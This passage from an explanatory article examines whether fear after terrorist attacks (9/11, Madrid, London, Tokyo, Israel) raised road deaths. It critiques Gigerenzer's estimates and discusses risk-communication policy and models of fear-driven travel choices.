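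In 2002, motorcyclists made up 880 of the 1,157 road deaths above the five-year average. Motorcyclist deaths had been rising since 1998 and continued to rise long after the attacks. A five-year average does not account for this trend, so Gigerenzer's method probably attributes some of these deaths to the attacks.

Among everyone else, deaths in 2002 were about 650 above the average of 2001 and 2003. That is again less than half of Gigerenzer's estimate of 1,595, and it could have causes other than the attacks. It may also somewhat understate the attacks' effect, because the 2001 total already includes the first three months after them.

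## Attacks in other countries and the lessons for policy

If fear of mass deaths makes people switch to a more dangerous way of travelling, they should also switch after other attacks. Researchers have looked for this effect after terrorist attacks on public transport in Madrid, London and Tokyo, and in Israel, where attacks went on for years.

### Madrid, London and Tokyo

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. In *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, López-Rousseau (2005) analyzed train travel, highway traffic and fatal highway accidents in Spain in the following months. Spaniards travelled 4 to 6 percent less by train for two months. But they also drove less, and fatal highway accidents fell, so the data supported only the first part of the dread hypothesis, that people avoid the form of transport that was attacked.

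Gigerenzer offers three possible reasons: Spain has less of a car culture than the United States, its public transport is better, and after decades of terrorism Spaniards may have reacted more calmly to another attack. Car registrations fit the first reason, with 808 cars per 1,000 people in the United States in 2001 and 586 in Spain in 2004. American driving also rose most in states with more cars and highways per inhabitant. Still, Spain had more than one car for every two people, and a shortage of cars can't explain why traffic fell there.

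Madrid is also a weak test of whether people who give up the train drive instead. Far more Spaniards travel by road than by rail, so a 4 to 6 percent drop in train travel would hardly show up in national traffic even if every lost trip became a car trip. Thomas Baumert studied Madrid for von Winterfeldt and Prager's three-city report, *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks* (2010). He found that the city's buses and metro lost passengers only on the day of the bombings, but he had no figures for the short-distance trains that the bombers attacked.

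On July 7, 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus in London killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues estimated how many people would have used the underground without the attacks. For each four-week period of the year, they fitted a straight line to the passenger numbers for that period in the previous ten years and extended it to 2005. Unlike Gigerenzer's five-year average, this method allows for long-term trends. They made similar estimates for monthly road casualties and for the number of cyclists on London's main roads, though for cyclists they also had to use data from later years.

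| | Forecast | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground journeys, 36 weeks after the attacks | 788.8 million | 733.2 million | −7.1% |
| Cyclists counted, same 36 weeks | 932,168 | 1,030,806 | +10.6% |
| Cyclist casualties, July–December 2005 | 1,390 | 1,604 | +15.4% |
| Car casualties, July–December 2005 | 7,674 | 7,502 | −2.2% |

The forecasts for underground journeys and cyclists were almost exactly right for the months before the attacks, but cyclist casualties from January to June were already 2.8 percent above the forecast. If that excess would have continued without the attacks, the surplus for the second half of the year falls from 214 casualties to about 175.

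Almost all of these people were injured and survived. In an average year 16 cyclists died in London and 3,452 were injured, so 214 casualties would include about one death. Even the largest possible toll is small. Ayton's team cite 152.7 deaths per billion bicycle trips and 9.4 per billion underground trips. If people had made all 55.6 million missing underground journeys by bicycle, the extra deaths would have been:

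55.6 million × (152.7 − 9.4) per billion ≈ 8 deaths

Barbara Fasolo, Zhifang Ni and Lawrence Phillips, who studied London for the von Winterfeldt and Prager report, agree that Londoners cycled more but found no rise in accident or fatality rates. The baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Cyclist casualties had been falling for ten years and Ayton's forecasts extend that trend, so casualties that merely stopped falling would count as a surplus. Also, if more people are cycling, the number of accidents can rise while the rate stays the same.

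As in the United States, nobody knows whether the new cyclists were the people who had stopped taking the underground. But the effect of fear is easier to show in London, because passengers did not face new security queues. In another study for the three-city report, Fynnwin Prager and colleagues estimated that the underground lost 22.5 million journeys in four months. After allowing for station closures, delays, weather and the economy, they attributed about 82 percent of the loss to a greater sense of risk. Londoners, too, had lived through decades of bombings, so experience of terrorism can't be the whole reason for Spain's milder reaction.

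In Tokyo, even the first part of the hypothesis did not hold. A sarin gas attack on the subway killed 12 people in March 1995, but the same report finds no significant drop in passengers afterward. Its suggested reasons include a lack of other ways to travel and the Kobe earthquake, which had killed more than 6,000 people two months earlier.

### Road deaths without a change of transport

Israelis changed how they travelled during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Becker and Rubinstein (2004), in *Fear and the Response to Terrorism*, found that a suicide attack on a bus reduced bus use by about 20 percentage points over the following month, while more people took taxis. They did not examine whether this shift led to more road deaths.

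Guy Stecklov and Joshua Goldstein studied road deaths after terror attacks in a 2004 paper, which the Princeton Weekly Bulletin described in *Study offers insight into social impacts of terror attacks* (2005). They examined 63 attacks over 18 months and found 35 percent more fatal accidents on the third day after an attack. After attacks that killed at least ten people, the increase was 69 percent. They adjusted for the amount of traffic, so more driving alone can't explain the increase.

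They did not know the cause. Serious nonfatal accidents did not increase, nor did fatal accidents on other days. They suggested that some of the crashes were suicides, because other studies had found more suicides and traffic deaths three days after well-publicized suicides and murders. Another reaction to stress or violence was also possible. An effect on one day out of several could be chance, but that is less likely if larger attacks have a larger effect. In *Societal responses to continued endemic terror*, Stecklov and Goldstein (2010) found the effect again in data through 2004, though these data overlap with the first study's. The response had not faded after several years of attacks and seemed to come sooner, which is further evidence against the idea that people simply get used to terrorism.

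A study published in JAMA Psychiatry in July 2026 found a similar pattern in the United States. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues looked at the ten days before and after ten of the deadliest mass shootings between 2008 and 2023. Brace reports in *Traffic Accidents Increase the Day After a Mass Shooting* that traffic deaths rose by 14.3 percent, or nearly 20 deaths, the day after a shooting. They did not rise after shootings in which nobody died. A mass shooting gives people no reason to drive instead of flying, so distress or distraction by the news is a more likely cause. The study can't distinguish between the two.

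Both findings make it more plausible that stress killed people on American roads in 2001. But in each study the increase lasted only one day, the third in Israel and the first in the United States. Gigerenzer's surplus was largest in January and March 2002. A brief shock can't explain deaths that long after the attacks, though lasting stress might.

### Gigerenzer's advice

The 9/11 Commission called on the government to fight terrorism with diplomacy, intelligence, law enforcement and every other element of national power. In 2006, Gigerenzer argued that counterterrorism should have a second goal, reducing the indirect damage. Attacks are hard to prevent even at great expense, and he thought reducing deaths from people's reactions would be easier and cheaper. The first step would be to make the problem known. Then the authorities could explain that terrorists can strike a second time through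 people's minds, and publish plain comparisons of risk, such as that of a nonstop flight with that of driving a dozen miles.

In his 2004 paper, Gigerenzer wrote only that informing the public could possibly save lives, and in 2006 he wrote of measures that can be "taken and tested". He expected that facts would not change everyone's behaviour but would help people understand and better control their first emotional reactions. In the German magazine article *Ironie des Terrors* (2006), Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier suggested that it might also help people to know how they typically respond to risk.

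Gigerenzer takes the same approach in his later work on risk literacy, the ability to understand and deal with risks. In *Risk savvy* (2014), he argues that anyone can learn to make better decisions about health, money and other matters without consulting an expert. The book includes a chapter on why people fear what is unlikely to kill them. By 2012 he had also added a condition to his account of September 11. To predict where fear will lead to deaths, the authorities need to know where people can easily do something dangerous instead, such as driving long distances. Evidence from London and Madrid supports this condition. In London, a campaign to keep people on the underground could have saved at most eight lives.

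Gigerenzer gives no figures for his claim that this would be cheaper. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate by Mark Stewart and John Mueller that the extra American spending on homeland security cost between $64 million and $600 million a year for each life saved. Regulators usually aim for $1 million to $10 million. An information campaign would not have to prevent many deaths to be better value. At $6.5 million per life, the value the Department of Homeland Security used, a campaign would be worth $65 million if it prevented ten deaths.

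### Do facts change how people travel?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people keep flying after an attack if someone tells them how the risks compare. Two studies offer some indirect support for the idea that they would. In a survey experiment, *Cognitive and Affective Processing of Risk Information*, people who received information about crime rated and ranked four pick-up points differently from people who received none. In *Perceived coping & concern predict terrorism preparedness in Australia*, people who thought an attack more likely had 1.45 times the odds of avoiding certain places or events. But the choices in the experiment were hypothetical, and the Australian result was barely significant and doesn't show that changing people's estimates would change what they do.

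A survey by Elias and colleagues in two Israeli cities gives more direct evidence that correct beliefs may not be enough. *Analysing the impact of COVID-19 risk perceptions on route choice behaviour* reports that people in the survey were less afraid of being in a terrorist attack than in a road crash, which matches the relative risks. Even so, many said they had avoided buses because of the threat of attacks, or would do so.

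Becker and Rubinstein have a theory of why this happens. In their model, fear makes a dangerous activity less enjoyable, even for people who know how small the danger is. For bus travel, it works roughly like this:

satisfaction = taste for bus rides × U(bus rides) / F + V(everything else)

U and V stand for the benefit people get from each kind of consumption. F measures fear. It equals 1 if there is none and rises with the danger and with the attention that attacks receive. If F is 1.25, a bus ride gives only 80 percent of its usual benefit. Becker and Rubinstein calculate that a loss of this size, together with ordinary aversion to risk, could account for the drop in bus travel even if nobody overestimated the danger.

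People can also reduce F by learning to control their fear, but this takes effort, which is more worthwhile for people who ride the bus often. Consistent with this, Becker and Rubinstein found that, after allowing for income, age and education, attacks did not affect how often frequent passengers took the bus. Occasional passengers accounted for the whole drop in bus use. This may be because frequent passengers had fewer alternatives, but the same pattern appeared in coffee shops, where regulars could easily have stayed at home.

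If this theory is right, many travellers in 2001 may have known that flying was safer and still preferred to drive. Publishing the odds would have helped only those who were mistaken about them. News coverage might matter more. The 2011 version of the paper reports that suicide attacks had almost no effect when a weekend or holiday followed and there was less coverage. The effect of coverage was strongest among less educated families and occasional users. A government can't easily tell the press to report less, but it can avoid repeating alarming messages.

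### If the cause was stress or airport delays

Gigerenzer's advice assumes that people chose to drive out of fear. If stress made them drive worse, authorities could warn drivers about distraction and check more of them for alcohol. The Israeli and mass-shooting studies suggest that the first few days matter most, which leaves little time to start a campaign after an attack.

If people drove to avoid delays at airports, the remedy would be faster screening. Gigerenzer's two goals would then conflict, because measures to prevent attacks would cause indirect damage. In his blog post *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes Mueller and Stewart, who write that screening and added costs lead to 500 extra road deaths a year. They value the annual loss at $3.2 billion.

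Mueller and Stewart cite the Cornell researchers' study of baggage screening, which estimated 129 deaths in the last three months of 2002. The figure of 500 a year probably comes from multiplying 129 by four, which gives 516. If so, they turned an already doubtful estimate for one quarter into a yearly toll that continued for a decade. Schneier had written that road deaths in the months after the attacks dwarfed the deaths in the attacks, and corrected "months" to "years". Even at 500 a year, the extra road deaths would take six years to equal the roughly 3,000 deaths on September 11.

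### Was it unreasonable to avoid planes?

Ayton and colleagues point out that travellers could not know that no series of hijackings would follow. Their fear is easier to call excessive in hindsight. The attacks might have been the first of many, and the attempted shoe bombing came only 14 weeks later. In London, four more bombers tried to attack public transport two weeks after the first bombings, but failed.

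Ayton's team compare the problem with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical model may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Meehl thought people should very rarely overrule the statistics in this way. In late 2001, a traveller had to decide whether September 11 was a similar exception that made the old accident figures useless.

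In his 2001 column, before anyone knew what would happen, Myers calculated how many planes terrorists would have to destroy each year to make flying as dangerous as driving. Air accidents had killed an average of 97 passengers a year in the late 1990s, and flying was 37 times safer per mile than driving, so the two would be equally dangerous at about 3,600 air deaths a year. He subtracted about 100 for ordinary accidents and divided the rest by 60 passengers per plane, which gives 58 planes a year. Sivak and Flannagan's later threshold of one September 11 a month comes to 48. Flying was therefore the safer choice even for a traveller who expected more attacks, unless they expected around 50 hijacked planes to crash every year.

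These calculations are for average drivers. For the safest drivers, driving and flying were about equally risky at 303 miles even before the attacks, so on shorter trips a small extra danger in flying could have been a good reason to drive. Air travel did fall most on short trips. But most drivers are less safe than that, and at Sivak and Flannagan's rates, even a 250-mile drive was more than 20 times as dangerous as a nonstop flight.

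The objection is stronger in London. People make about 1.1 billion underground journeys a year there, so attacks would have to kill around 158 people a year, as many as three attacks like the one on July 7, to make the underground as dangerous as cycling. A second attempt came within two weeks, so fearing attacks at that rate was much less far-fetched than fearing a hijacking every week.

Travellers also care about things other than safety. Driving instead of taking an average nonstop flight raised the driver's risk of death by about 1 in 200,000. If a life is valued at $6.5 million, avoiding that risk is worth about $33. Someone who would have paid that much to avoid several hours of terror on a plane was not obviously wrong to drive, although driving also put passengers and other people on the road at risk.

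Bodemer and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to dread disasters that kill many people at once. In their simplest example, a population of 40 has ten people in each of four generations. A disaster kills five young adults at once. Because they never have children, the population soon settles at 30. If the same number of young adults die one at a time over five steps, the population also falls to 30, but later. Over the whole period, the population loses 20 more people-years (the number of people alive, added up over time) in the sudden disaster than in the gradual deaths.

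More detailed simulations, including one with the 2010 population of the United States, gave similar results. In a simulated group of 160 people, the difference was smaller, and sometimes reversed, when the victims were old. The researchers recommend that governments respond to such disasters by encouraging births or immigration.

The result depends largely on timing, and it concerns disasters far larger than September 11. The simulated disasters killed 20 to 50 percent of an age group, or 30 percent of the whole population. Most importantly, the simulations compare events that kill the same number of people, while a traveller in 2001 chose between very unequal risks. Driving the length of an average flight would be justified only if a death in a plane crash counted as much as about 65 deaths on the road.

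Even the evolutionary model of McNamara and colleagues, which does give genes a reason to avoid shared disasters, favours flying on most trips. If λ is the risk of dying on a flight and μ the risk of dying on the same trip by car, the share of trips that evolution would favour making by plane is:

1 − λ / μ

With flying 65 times safer, that figure is 98 percent, but the model assumes that a crash kills everyone who flies that day.
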